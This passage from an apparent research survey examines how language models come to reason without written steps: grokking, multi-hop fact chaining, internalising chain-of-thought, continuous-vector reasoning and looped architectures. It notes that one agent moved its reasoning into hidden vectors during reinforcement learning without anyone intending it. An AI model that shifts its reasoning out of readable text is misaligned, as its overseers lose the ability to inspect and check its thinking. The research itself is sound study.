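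But this doesn't yet meet the definition of a discontinuity. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the two models or how their training differed, so nobody can say how large a rise to expect. GPT-5.2 was also better at arithmetic without repeats, and its new ability to use repeats may come from the same improvement. It gained only about one point from filler in Greenblatt's test. The effect is also limited, since repeats stop helping after five or ten copies.

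The comparison across models also lacks a continuous measure, which can show effects that accuracy misses. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B digits of pi as filler on multiplication, with ten solved examples, its accuracy stayed at about 70%. But the average log-probability it gave to the right answer rose by 0.33, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.4. Judged by accuracy alone, this model would fall below the threshold even though filler was already affecting its answers. The models that seem to gain nothing from repeats might show the same pattern, in which case the threshold would be partly a product of the scoring. Checking this requires the probabilities for models on both sides of the gap, preferably models from one family that differ only in size, with enough sizes to fill the range between 17% and 25%.

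## Sudden learning of internal steps during training

Developers rarely release training data or intermediate checkpoints for commercial models like those in the filler tests, so outsiders can't watch an ability form in them. Researchers instead study this in small transformers that they train themselves. Some of these networks learn their training examples early, fail on new examples for a long time, and then learn to generalise. This late generalisation, known as grokking, is the main evidence that internal reasoning steps can appear suddenly during training.

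### Grokking in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37 because the count starts again after 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%.

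They then found that the finished network adds by treating each number as a rotation. The number 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 50 is 50/113, so together they make one full turn and 37/113 of another, which points to 37. The next possible answer, 38, is only about three degrees away, so one rotation doesn't separate the two clearly. The network does the same calculation at five different speeds, or frequencies, and only the right answer fits all five well.

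Knowing these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for the method in earlier checkpoints. They calculated a restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's output. This loss falls as the general method improves. They also calculated an excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training sums. This loss rises as the network comes to depend on the general method instead of memorised answers. The two measures divide training into three phases:

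- Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400): the network learns the training sums by heart and doesn't yet use the five frequencies.
- Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400): the ordinary training and test losses stay flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, because the general circuit is growing.
- Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000): the network sheds its memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly drops.

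Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to drive the last two phases. Under this rule, only weights that keep lowering the loss stay large. The general circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation to get the sums right, so weight decay gradually favours it. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites later work that used this explanation to correctly predict "ungrokking", where a network goes back to memorising if its training continues on too few examples.

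Harsh scoring can't explain this jump, because the test loss, a continuous measure, also drops sharply. The restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs earlier, but Nanda and colleagues could calculate it only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used. They had no way to predict when a network would grok. Developers could use such a measure as a warning of a new ability only if they had already seen another model learn it in the same way.

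### Learning to chain two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) also found grokking on two-hop questions, which are questions like "When was Barack's wife born?" They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random facts, 40,000 in total. The model saw 5% of these facts only on their own. The researchers used the other 38,000 to generate two-hop questions, some for training and others for testing.

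With 7.2 two-hop questions per fact, an eight-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never answered more than 9.2% of new questions correctly. Its accuracy on new questions came close to 100% only after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. Accuracy kept improving during the extra training, so the ability emerged late but not especially suddenly.

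In the finished model, the lower layers find the bridge (Michelle) and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact. Wang and colleagues traced how this circuit formed by swapping activations between runs at different checkpoints. The bridge was already present in the middle of the network when the model had just finished memorising, but its influence on the answer grew afterwards. Before that increase, the model had probably memorised each two-hop answer separately.

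The number of items each solution must store helps explain the change. Memorisation requires storing 38,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, or 311,600 items in total. The general circuit stores each fact at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers, so it needs no more than 76,000 items. With 18 two-hop questions per fact, memorisation would require 722,000 items, while the limit for the general circuit would stay at 76,000. At that ratio, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities and facts without changing the ratio did not produce this speed-up.

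The model never learned to combine facts it had seen only in isolation, even after 2 million training steps. It had stored these facts in its lower layers, but training had never required it to store them in the upper layers too, where the second lookup takes place.

On comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, the model again generalised only after long training, but this time it could compare people using facts it had never seen in a comparison. It looks up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. Frontier models similarly add two recalled numbers much more reliably than they chain two lookups. Wang and colleagues suggest letting layers share stored facts, which looped models can do.

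They also tested whether grokking could help with problems that written reasoning had not solved, using a harder version of the comparison task in which the model had to work out missing ages from thousands of other comparisons. A small transformer trained on these facts until it grokked scored 99.3%, while guessing would score about 33%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the relevant facts in its prompt, scored 37.3% when it answered directly and 12.0% when it wrote out its reasoning. Most of its written answers wrongly concluded that the question could not be decided. The comparison favours the small model, which had trained on nothing else, and current models may do much better than Gemini did in 2024. But the result gives some support to the premise that latent reasoning can give a model abilities it lacks when it writes out its steps.

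### The second hop spreads fact by fact

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used the same numbers of facts and training questions but tested each hop separately. After memorising, their model learned to answer new questions about facts that had appeared in other two-hop questions. Later, and more slowly, it learned to answer questions whose first hop used a fact it had seen only on its own, but it never learned to answer those whose second hop used such a fact. This fits the earlier failure on Wang and colleagues' hardest questions, which used such facts for both hops.

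Ye and colleagues tested what the second hop requires by removing every training question that used certain facts as the second hop. The training data still included these facts on their own and as first hops. The model failed on new questions that needed them as second hops, while its performance on other questions did not change. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable earlier in training.

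This suggests a stricter condition than the one that seemed to explain Karmim and colleagues' results. The model may need to have used the particular fact about the bridge as a second hop, even if the bridge itself has already appeared in two-hop text. If so, the ability spreads from fact to fact, starting with the most common ones, although it looks general in the average score.

Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge from the model's activations long before the model could reason with it. During memorisation, they decoded the right bridge 92% of the time for facts used in two-hop training questions, but copying those activations into another question almost never produced the answer that the new bridge should have given. Copying began to work once the model generalised, when its activations for the same bridge had become similar across different questions.

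A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went through the same phases but less neatly. Its representations of each bridge became consistent early, while its accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts rose later. Its ability to use isolated facts as first hops fluctuated widely between checkpoints. Generalisation that is sudden in a tiny model may therefore be slower and noisier in a larger one, though this evidence comes from only one larger model.

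### Longer chains need far more examples

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions a small model needs to learn to answer questions with two, three and four hops. They invented 500 people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on all the single facts and a sample of the multi-hop questions, then tested it on new questions. The table shows the smallest number of training questions, among those they tried, that brought accuracy above 80%.

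| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Three | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Each extra hop required ten times as many training questions, although these made up a smaller share of all possible questions. The researchers traced most of this increase to the number of ways to combine relations. When they always used the same relations for the first two of the four hops, 20,000 questions were enough. In tests with fewer people and relations, GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters needed about as much data as the small one.

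Accuracy also jumped as the amount of training data increased. On four-hop questions, it rose from 6.3% with 1 million training questions to 100% with 2 million. On three-hop questions, it rose from 4.9% with 100,000 to 94.6% with 200,000. For each number of hops, all models trained for the same number of steps. Those with less data might have learned the task with more training, so the jump could partly reflect when training stopped. More data did speed up learning. At step 5,000, a model trained on 400,000 three-hop questions scored 100%, while one trained on 200,000 scored 10%.

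The tenfold increase in data per hop suggests how requirements might grow for large models, but it isn't a usable forecast, because natural text has far more relations and they appear very unevenly. To illustrate what a similar rule would imply, suppose a model needs ten times as many examples to learn three hops as two, and useful three-hop examples are also ten times rarer in its training text. It would then need 100 times as much text. If developers tripled their training data with each generation, that would take about four generations. Progress could then come in sudden gains of one hop, separated by long waits.

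Developers could shorten the delay by ordering training examples from easy to hard. Yao and colleagues trained a model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones. The model reached 100% accuracy on four-hop questions with 232,000 training questions, 100,000 of them four-hop. Without the easier questions, it needed 2 million. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start helped much less. Ordinary pre-training is more like the mixture, since it presents documents of every difficulty together.

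### Why several parts can appear at once

A model can't answer a four-hop question until it can do all four lookups in sequence. A circuit for one lookup doesn't help if it receives the wrong input or if later layers can't use its output. Training rewards only the final answer, so it does little to improve any one circuit while the others are missing.

Suppose the signal for the right answer is the product of the strengths of three parts. If each has a strength of 0.1, the signal is 0.001, and raising one part to 0.2 adds 0.001. If each has a strength of 0.5, the signal is 0.125, and the same increase in one part adds 0.025, or 25 times as much. Each part's growth speeds up the growth of the others, so a long period of almost no progress can end in a rapid rise, even if the parts were already weakly present.

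Yao and colleagues saw this pattern inside their four-hop model. They swapped activations at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart to find which layers handled each bridge. Circuits for the first, second and third bridges all appeared at around step 17,000, each in different layers. When they trained a model on easier questions first, the circuits appeared one after another, because each stage trained the model on a shorter chain that the next stage could extend. Changing the order of the training data can therefore split one large jump into several smaller ones.

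Models can learn some parts of a skill suddenly and others more gradually. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) studied transformers that learned to solve algebra problems from examples in the prompt. Models trained with different random seeds went through the same stages in the same order, and their loss dropped or levelled off at each stage. But some of the later mechanisms developed more gradually than the early ones.

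### Why the total can stay smooth

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a mathematical theory of how skills that appear suddenly at different times can add up to smooth overall improvement. They assume that models learn separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most useful, which are the ones needed most often. The kth unit helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(α+1). Once a model has learned n units, the loss it could still remove is proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many units cuts that loss by a factor of about 2.5. Total loss therefore falls smoothly, even though the model either has or lacks each unit.

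One test of the theory trained a small network on 500 tasks. For each task, the network received 100 random bits and had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. A marker in the input identified the task, and the most common task appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. On each task, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss across tasks fell smoothly.

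The pattern is less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it fell across several sizes. The theory can explain this if predicting most tokens requires many skills. But as the researchers acknowledge, a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and some sharp drops could be due to chance because they had only one run per size.

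The theory also treats skills as independent, which is unlikely for multi-hop reasoning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes a "domino" model in which learning one skill sets off the next. With α = 0.4, the hundredth skill takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first in Michaud and colleagues' model, but about 100 times as long in the domino model with common optimisers. Both models allow many sudden gains while total loss falls smoothly.

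*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) provides more direct evidence of such gains. It splits the training loss by groups of examples and by directions of change in the model's weights. This reveals many abrupt improvements that are not visible in the averaged loss curve, in both natural language and artificial tasks.

The same averaging could happen in a test of latent reasoning. Suppose a test has 1,000 two-hop questions, each requiring a different second fact, and the model learns to use ten of these facts between consecutive checkpoints. Its score rises by one percentage point at each checkpoint. But if the model fails 600 of the questions only because it lacks one shared mechanism, its score could jump by 60 points when it learns that mechanism. Michaud and colleagues likewise expect sharp improvement on a task that depends on one unit, or on several that the model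 learns at about the same time.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that second hops are mostly separate skills, so overall capability is more likely to rise smoothly as a model learns them. A general way to use filler positions is a better candidate for a shared mechanism, since it could help with many kinds of problem at once.

### From repeated data to a single pass

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, states that language models often acquire this ability suddenly, through phase transitions. But the case it describes in detail is Wang and colleagues' experiment with small transformers, which were trained on the same questions many times. A large model is trained on most of its text about once. It can't have memorised the answers in text it hasn't been trained on yet, so the long delay between doing well on training data and doing well on test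 data should mostly disappear.

Learning may still be sudden. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still dropped sharply after some time. In ordinary pre-training, Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia models also suddenly learned to continue repeated sequences. Pre-training does include some repetition, because well-known facts appear in many documents in different words.

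Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them became low and stable, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense or specialist knowledge. Accuracy on the matched questions jumped some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off. This happened at different times for different groups, so the model never generalised across all of them at once.

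The choice of questions probably exaggerates these leaps. The study focused on questions that the model began answering correctly at some checkpoint and still answered correctly at every later one, and grouped them by that first checkpoint. Each group's accuracy must therefore reach 100% at that checkpoint and stay there, even if the model's average score rises smoothly. Ten checkpoints are also too few to distinguish a sudden change from one that takes a tenth of the training run. In addition, the benchmarks don't isolate latent reasoning.

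They also measured the routes that training texts took through OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. On texts where the loss had already levelled off, the routes of different texts kept becoming more similar, which suggests that the model was still replacing separate solutions with shared ones. This measurement doesn't depend on how they grouped the benchmark questions. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that in Pythia, internal features that responded to particular words developed into more abstract grammatical ones even after accuracy had stopped rising. A large model can therefore keep changing internally while its score stays flat, as happened in modular addition, but neither study shows that such changes lead to a jump in multi-hop reasoning.

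In Wen and colleagues' tests of OLMo3-32B checkpoints, accuracy on some two-hop questions swung up and down instead of rising once and staying high. A large model can evidently start and stop using a second hop quickly, which does not fit the simple account in which a general circuit forms and permanently replaces memorised answers.

A change in training data could produce a broader jump between one model and the next. *Physics of Language Models* recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pre-training, because later training tends to be better at strengthening existing skills than at adding missing ones. The results of Karmim and colleagues support this for small models. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions raised accuracy to 76% after the best pre-training mix, but to only 8% when pre-training had included no two-hop text. A developer who added such text on a wide range of subjects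 could make many second hops usable in one model, and a forecast based only on model size or training compute would miss the gain.

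## Training written steps into the network

Developers can also create latent reasoning on purpose. They train a model to write out its steps, then delete the steps from its training examples a few at a time until the model answers without writing any. Researchers call this internalisation. It can give a network abilities that the same network doesn't learn from questions and answers alone.

### Deleting the steps in stages

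*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) used multiplication as its main test. To multiply 12 by 34, a model can write down 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, then add them to get 408. The researchers reversed the digits of every number because carrying starts with the units. The model therefore saw "2 1 × 4 3" and learned to write "8 4 + 0 6 3" before the answer, "8 0 4". The researchers then deleted these intermediate steps from the training examples one symbol at a time, starting from the left. After six deletions, nothing remained between the question and the answer.

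For longer numbers, they deleted eight tokens in each pass through the training data. The table shows how well GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, multiplied without writing any steps.

| Digits in each number | Length of the written steps | Trained on answers only | Steps deleted in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 46 tokens | 29% | 100% |
| Five | 74 tokens | 1% | 95% |
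| Seven | 148 tokens | 0% | 95% |
| Nine | 246 tokens | 0% | 99% |

The same model scored 100% at every length when it wrote out its steps, but writing them out took 11 times as long on nine-digit numbers. MathGLM, an arithmetic model about 17 times larger, scored 90% on five-digit numbers without written steps. Other researchers taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without staged deletion, by mixing shorter and longer problems.

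Twelve layers can't do 246 steps one after another, but multiplication doesn't require that. Two nine-digit numbers have 81 pairs of digits to multiply, and a network can multiply many pairs at once, at different positions. A model that has internalised a long text may therefore be doing only a short chain of dependent steps.

In the seven-digit run, accuracy fluctuated as the steps disappeared, briefly falling to zero before recovering. Deng and colleagues needed two precautions to get through such drops. After each deletion, they reset the optimiser, which adjusts the weights using a record of past changes. They also deleted extra tokens about 2% of the time, so that the next stage was not completely new to the model. Without these extra deletions, accuracy fell to zero after about 50 tokens were gone and never fully recovered.

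Training also failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. Deleting from the end of the steps worked much worse than deleting from the beginning, perhaps because the last steps depend on earlier ones and the model has few positions left in which to compute them. Even with the standard schedule, one nine-digit run failed while another that differed only in its random seed learned the task. On 11-digit numbers, the model never succeeded without any written steps, but with some of them deleted its accuracy stayed above 70% and it ran four times as fast.

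### Why direct training stalls

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-layer transformer, the smallest model that could learn four-digit multiplication through staged deletion. The transformer scored 100% with staged deletion but about 1% when trained only on answers, and a 12-layer network trained only on answers did no better. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 had reached 29% with answer-only training, but it had already gone through ordinary pretraining and was trained on ten times as many examples.

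The difficulty comes from the middle digits of the answer. In 12 × 34, the units digit depends on one product, 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit depends on two, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model must write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4. With two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products, four of them directly and six through the carry. The model has to combine digits from many places in the question, which researchers call a long-range dependency.

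Under direct training, the network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. Its loss on the other four levelled off. These four digits were the only remaining source of error, but no small change to the weights improved them. The network got about 81% of individual digits right, so partial credit would have made it look close to success even though it had stopped improving. Training for 60 passes instead of 13 made no difference. The network never fitted its training examples, so this was not the delay seen in grokking.

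In the network trained by staged deletion, attention heads in the first layer read pairs of digits and stored their products at various positions in the question and answer. The second layer then gathered the products needed for each answer digit. Staged deletion probably makes this method easier to learn because each stage moves only a small part of the calculation inside the network, while the remaining text still guides the rest.

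Bai and colleagues tested this explanation by training the two-layer network without written steps but with a second training target. At each answer digit, the network also had to predict the running total, which would be 8, 10 and 4 in the example above. It scored 99%, so the network had already been big enough. It had lacked a training signal for the intermediate values, and written steps are one way to provide it.

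*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to the format instead. Writing the digits in a single line separates those that are used together. In a two-dimensional grid of products, each step needs only nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters can do the task. The grid doesn't help a language model that has to read ordinary text, but the result suggests that the failure is poor evidence of how hard multiplication is.

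### A proof for a simple task

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that training by staged deletion works on one task. The network receives n random bits and must say whether a secret subset of k of them contains an odd or even number of ones. Earlier work proved that when k grows in proportion to n, standard training methods that use only the answers do no better than chance with any reasonable number of examples.

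Written steps make the task easy. With 16 secret bits, the model can combine the bits in pairs to get eight results, then combine those into four, two and finally one. Deleting these 15 results one at a time would take 15 stages, but Huang and colleagues delete a whole level at once, which takes only four, or log₂ k stages for k secret bits. With 1,024 secret bits, their method takes ten stages instead of 1,023.

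A transformer with log₂ k layers, trained this way, provably learns to give the answer in one forward pass with an error close to zero. The number of examples it needs per stage grows only slightly faster than n². In a test with 30 bits, 16 of them secret, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy. Its loss jumped each time a level was deleted, then quickly returned to near zero as another layer learned to do that level's computation.

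The proof depends on strong simplifications. Training changes only the attention weights, and a fixed function that already computes the parity of two bits replaces the usual layer components. The researchers also decide in advance which layer handles which level, restrict what each position can read, and round the weights after every update so that finished layers don't change. Filler tokens replace the deleted steps. Ordinary reasoning text isn't divided into levels like these, so nobody knows how to apply the shorter schedule to a language model. Still, the result shows that changing the training schedule alone can make a practically unlearnable task easy to learn.

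### Vectors in place of words

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) replaced written steps with vectors, a method they called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Each vector is the last layer's hidden state, normally used to choose the next word, fed straight back in as the next input. They started from a GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps, and in each training stage they replaced another step with one or two vectors. The training didn't require a vector to encode the step it replaced, only to help predict the remaining text and the answer.

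Coconut was tested on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists many statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus", and the model must find the chain that connects two of the terms.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Vectors, but no stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
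| Stages, but no vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

The vectors did not help on either test without the staged schedule. On ProsQA, the schedule alone produced nearly all of the gain. On the word problems, adding the vectors to the schedule raised the score by 12.5 points, but Coconut still did worse than written steps.

Adding more vectors may not close that gap. Hao and colleagues found that two vectors per step worked better than one, but *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% as the total number of vectors rose from 6 to 21. The model didn't learn to use the extra vectors. Hao told Quanta Magazine, in *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, that he suspected Coconut would do better if it were trained to reason in vectors from the start.

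*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for the weakness in arithmetic. Writing a token works like rounding. If a model's internal estimate of a number is slightly off but still closest to 86, the model writes "86" and the error disappears. A vector isn't rounded, so it carries the error into the next step, where it can grow. The lack of rounding may help with search, because a vector can keep several options open. The paper's proofs also imply that training without stages must fail, as it did for Hao and colleagues, but the proofs rest on assumptions about how confident each kind of model is.

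Results from CODI, another method for reasoning in vectors, suggest that the arithmetic weakness can be avoided. One model learns to solve each problem both with written steps and with vectors. Training pulls the hidden states of the vector version towards those of the written version, a technique called self-distillation. *SIM-CoT* (2025) contrasts this with Coconut, whose vectors get their training signal from the answer. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), CODI was the first method of this kind to match written steps on GSM8K.

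In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) retrained these models on GPT-2 and got a similar result. CODI scored 41.8% on the word problems, against 41.9% for written steps, and fell to 25.6% when they removed its vectors. On the ProsQA logic puzzles, CODI scored 80%, about the same as written steps. Coconut scored 98%, and a version trained in the same stages but with ordinary placeholder tokens scored 95.4%. Both experiments therefore indicate that the success on logic puzzles comes mainly from the staged schedule.

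### Agents that switch between vectors and text

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and neither Coconut nor CODI can use tools while it reasons in vectors. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adapted Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, into a system called HybridAgent that switches between text and vectors. HybridAgent writes text when it needs to run code or search the web. When it produces a special marker, it starts feeding its hidden states back in through a small added network, and continues until one of them matches an exit marker.

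The researchers took 54,000 worked examples and marked many of the reasoning steps as hidden. They first taught the model the format, then trained it to continue from its own vectors instead of the original words. This second stage raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 73.8% to 84.2%. The same base model trained on ordinary text scored 83.8%, so the hidden steps worked about as well as written ones.

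Reinforcement learning then put HybridAgent ahead of the best text-based agent built on the same base model. The table shows a small lead in mathematics and a larger one on agent tasks.

| Test | Model size | Best text agent | HybridAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 14 billion | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 14 billion | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GAIA (questions that need tools) | 8 billion | 38.8% | 43.7% |
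| WebWalker (finding facts on websites) | 8 billion | 32.0% | 42.5% |

These vectors are much closer to words than Coconut's, because the training pushes each one towards the representation of the word it replaces. Swapping every vector for the nearest word in the vocabulary lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score by only one point. The hidden steps did not shorten the mathematical reasoning much. On 560 maths problems, this model used an average of 284 written tokens and 183 hidden steps, or 467 in total, compared with 497 written tokens for the text agent. HybridAgent mostly seems to do ordinary reasoning without printing all of it, although across the full range of tests it cut the total number of steps by up to 54%.

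### A new capability or a cheaper one

Staged deletion reduced the computation needed for multiplication but didn't improve the model's best score, which was already 100% with written steps. On word problems, it lowered the best score. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, scored 68% with written steps and 51% after they were removed, compared with 38% when trained on answers only. Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, benefited less, scoring only three points higher than when trained on answers only.

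GPT-2's latent reasoning improved enough to raise its no-CoT score on five-digit multiplication from 1% to 95%, with no change in size or depth. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this gain, because the loss on the middle digits, which is a continuous measure, stayed flat under direct training and fell once Bai and colleagues added the missing training signal. If a developer used staged deletion between two releases, no-CoT scores could jump on the tasks it covered, while the model's best scores would hardly change.

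The logic puzzles are the best evidence for a new capability, because the models solved more of them without written steps than with them. Hao and colleagues found that the model with written steps often followed a wrong path and then produced a false link to reach an answer. But that model had learned to write only one path per puzzle. A model trained to write down several paths and reject the bad ones might do just as well, and then the advantage of leaving out written steps would again be mainly efficiency.

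HybridAgent's lead on agent tasks could also reflect a new capability. On 100 hard maths and science questions, the text agent did not catch up even when both agents could make up to 64 attempts. However, the two agents nearly tied after supervised training, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to hidden reasoning. They were trained on different formats, and the reinforcement learning may have suited one format better.

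A sudden gain across many tasks would need a much more general schedule than Deng and colleagues'. Their schedule deletes eight tokens per pass through the data, so deleting 246 tokens takes 31 passes, and deleting a 10,000-token chain of thought would take 1,250. These studies also don't show that internalising one kind of problem helps with others. HybridAgent comes closest to a general method, since its training covers several subjects, but it adds a hidden channel instead of fitting more work into each forward pass.

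### Could pressure for short answers do the same?

Developers may penalise long answers during reinforcement learning to save time and money. This resembles staged deletion, because the model starts with written steps and gradually drops them while still having to answer correctly. Training would also regulate the pace, because a model that dropped steps too quickly would make mistakes and lose reward, which would push it to write more again.

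This may create latent reasoning, but that is a conjecture. Huang and colleagues note that chains of thought become much shorter after self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and suggest that the model may be internalising steps in a similar way. But a model can also shorten its text by dropping repetition, polite phrases and unnecessary checks. Shorter text is evidence of internalisation only if the model also gets better at answering without writing any steps.

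*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* provides the closest direct evidence. During reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter model moved more and more of its work into vectors, although the reward neither favoured vectors nor penalised length. A model can therefore move its reasoning out of the visible text without anyone intending it. But supervised training had already built a hidden channel and taught the model to use it. An ordinary transformer penalised for length has no such channel, so it would have to fit the missing steps into its existing layers.

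Internalising steps through length pressure in reinforcement learning would probably be harder than through staged deletion, for two reasons. First, Deng and colleagues gave the model the exact text of the remaining steps at every stage, while reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final result. Second, their schedule kept deleting steps even when accuracy collapsed, and the model recovered later. A reward for correct answers would push the model back to writing out the steps before its accuracy could recover. Length pressure therefore seems more likely to internalise easy steps gradually than to produce a sudden jump, though the accumulated change could still look like a jump to a developer who compared only two releases.

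## Looped architectures and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Staged deletion and length penalties make better use of the layers a model already has. Looping adds computation by running layers more than once, and a developer can introduce it in a single release. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reportedly uses a limited form of looping. It also solves much harder problems without written steps than OpenAI's earlier models did, so it is the most important case so far for judging whether latent reasoning can improve suddenly.

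### How a looped model works

The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B shows the process in its simplest form. After the first pass through its 22 layers, when an ordinary transformer would choose the next token, Nanbeige sends the vectors back into layer 1 and runs all the layers again. The model produces no readable text between the two passes. The second pass uses the same weights but can compute something different because its input has changed.

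Looping saves memory on weights but doesn't reduce computation, as Raschka explains. Nanbeige's layers need about half as many weights as those of a 44-layer model, but they do about as much arithmetic for each token. The model must also store as many keys and values as a 44-layer model, because each pass produces different ones. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the two passes, which halved the storage but made the model worse. They also found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than adding loops to a pretrained model.

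Some designs let the number of loops vary from token to token. The Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that repeats a single layer, calculates after each loop a probability of stopping, and it stops once these probabilities add up to more than a threshold. ByteDance's Ouro uses a similar gate to select which of its four passes supplies the output. If the gate gave the first three passes probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40% and the threshold were 80%, the model would use the third pass. The released code still computes all four passes. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a small network called a router sets how many times each token goes through the shared layers based on the token's vector, so the same word can get one loop in an easy sentence and three in a hard one.

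### Where the gains from extra loops stop

Huginn is the best-known attempt to run many loops. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to give a model more computation per answer without making it write more. They argue that hidden states may capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Its input passes through two initial layers, then repeatedly through a shared stack of four, and finally through two more. Eight loops make 36 layer applications, and 64 loops make 260. Each loop also receives the output of the initial layers, so information about the original text isn't lost.

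Geiping and colleagues varied Huginn's number of loops at random during training, so that users could choose the number later. The benefit of more loops depended on the task. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Huginn's score largely levelled off after about eight loops. On GSM8K word problems and HumanEval's short programming tasks, its score kept rising with more loops. Huginn can still write a chain of thought, so these gains don't show that the loops replaced written steps.

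*Beyond Parameters*, another 2025 study Raschka describes, examined memory and reasoning separately. With the number of parameters fixed, looping hardly changed how much information a model could store, but it improved performance on multi-step maths problems. A looped model should therefore gain more on questions that combine facts than on questions that need only one. Scores that mix the two kinds of question would hide part of the gain.

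The benefits of looping also have to justify the extra computation. Mixture-of-Recursions did worse than an ordinary transformer at 135 million parameters, the smallest size tested. Larger versions caught up and often did better, especially when trained with little compute, but with the most training compute, several of the models were very close. *SMELT* (2026) compares looped and ordinary models that use about the same computation per token, number of parameters and storage for keys and values. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice and use narrower vectors to offset the extra computation. In experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, the looped design needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

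If training compute grows fivefold a year, a saving of that size is worth about two to six weeks of progress, which is useful to a developer but far from a jump. However, loss measures how well a model predicts all kinds of text, and multi-step reasoning may matter for only a small part of that text, so latent reasoning could improve more than the loss suggests.

*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) tests a different kind of recurrence, from one token to the next. The model's next input combines the last hidden state for the previous token with the token it has just written. This resembles Coconut, except that the model still writes every token. A version with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to competition maths problems and was at least as accurate as before. The solutions were no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. The researchers also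 didn't check whether adding ordinary layers would shorten the solutions just as much.

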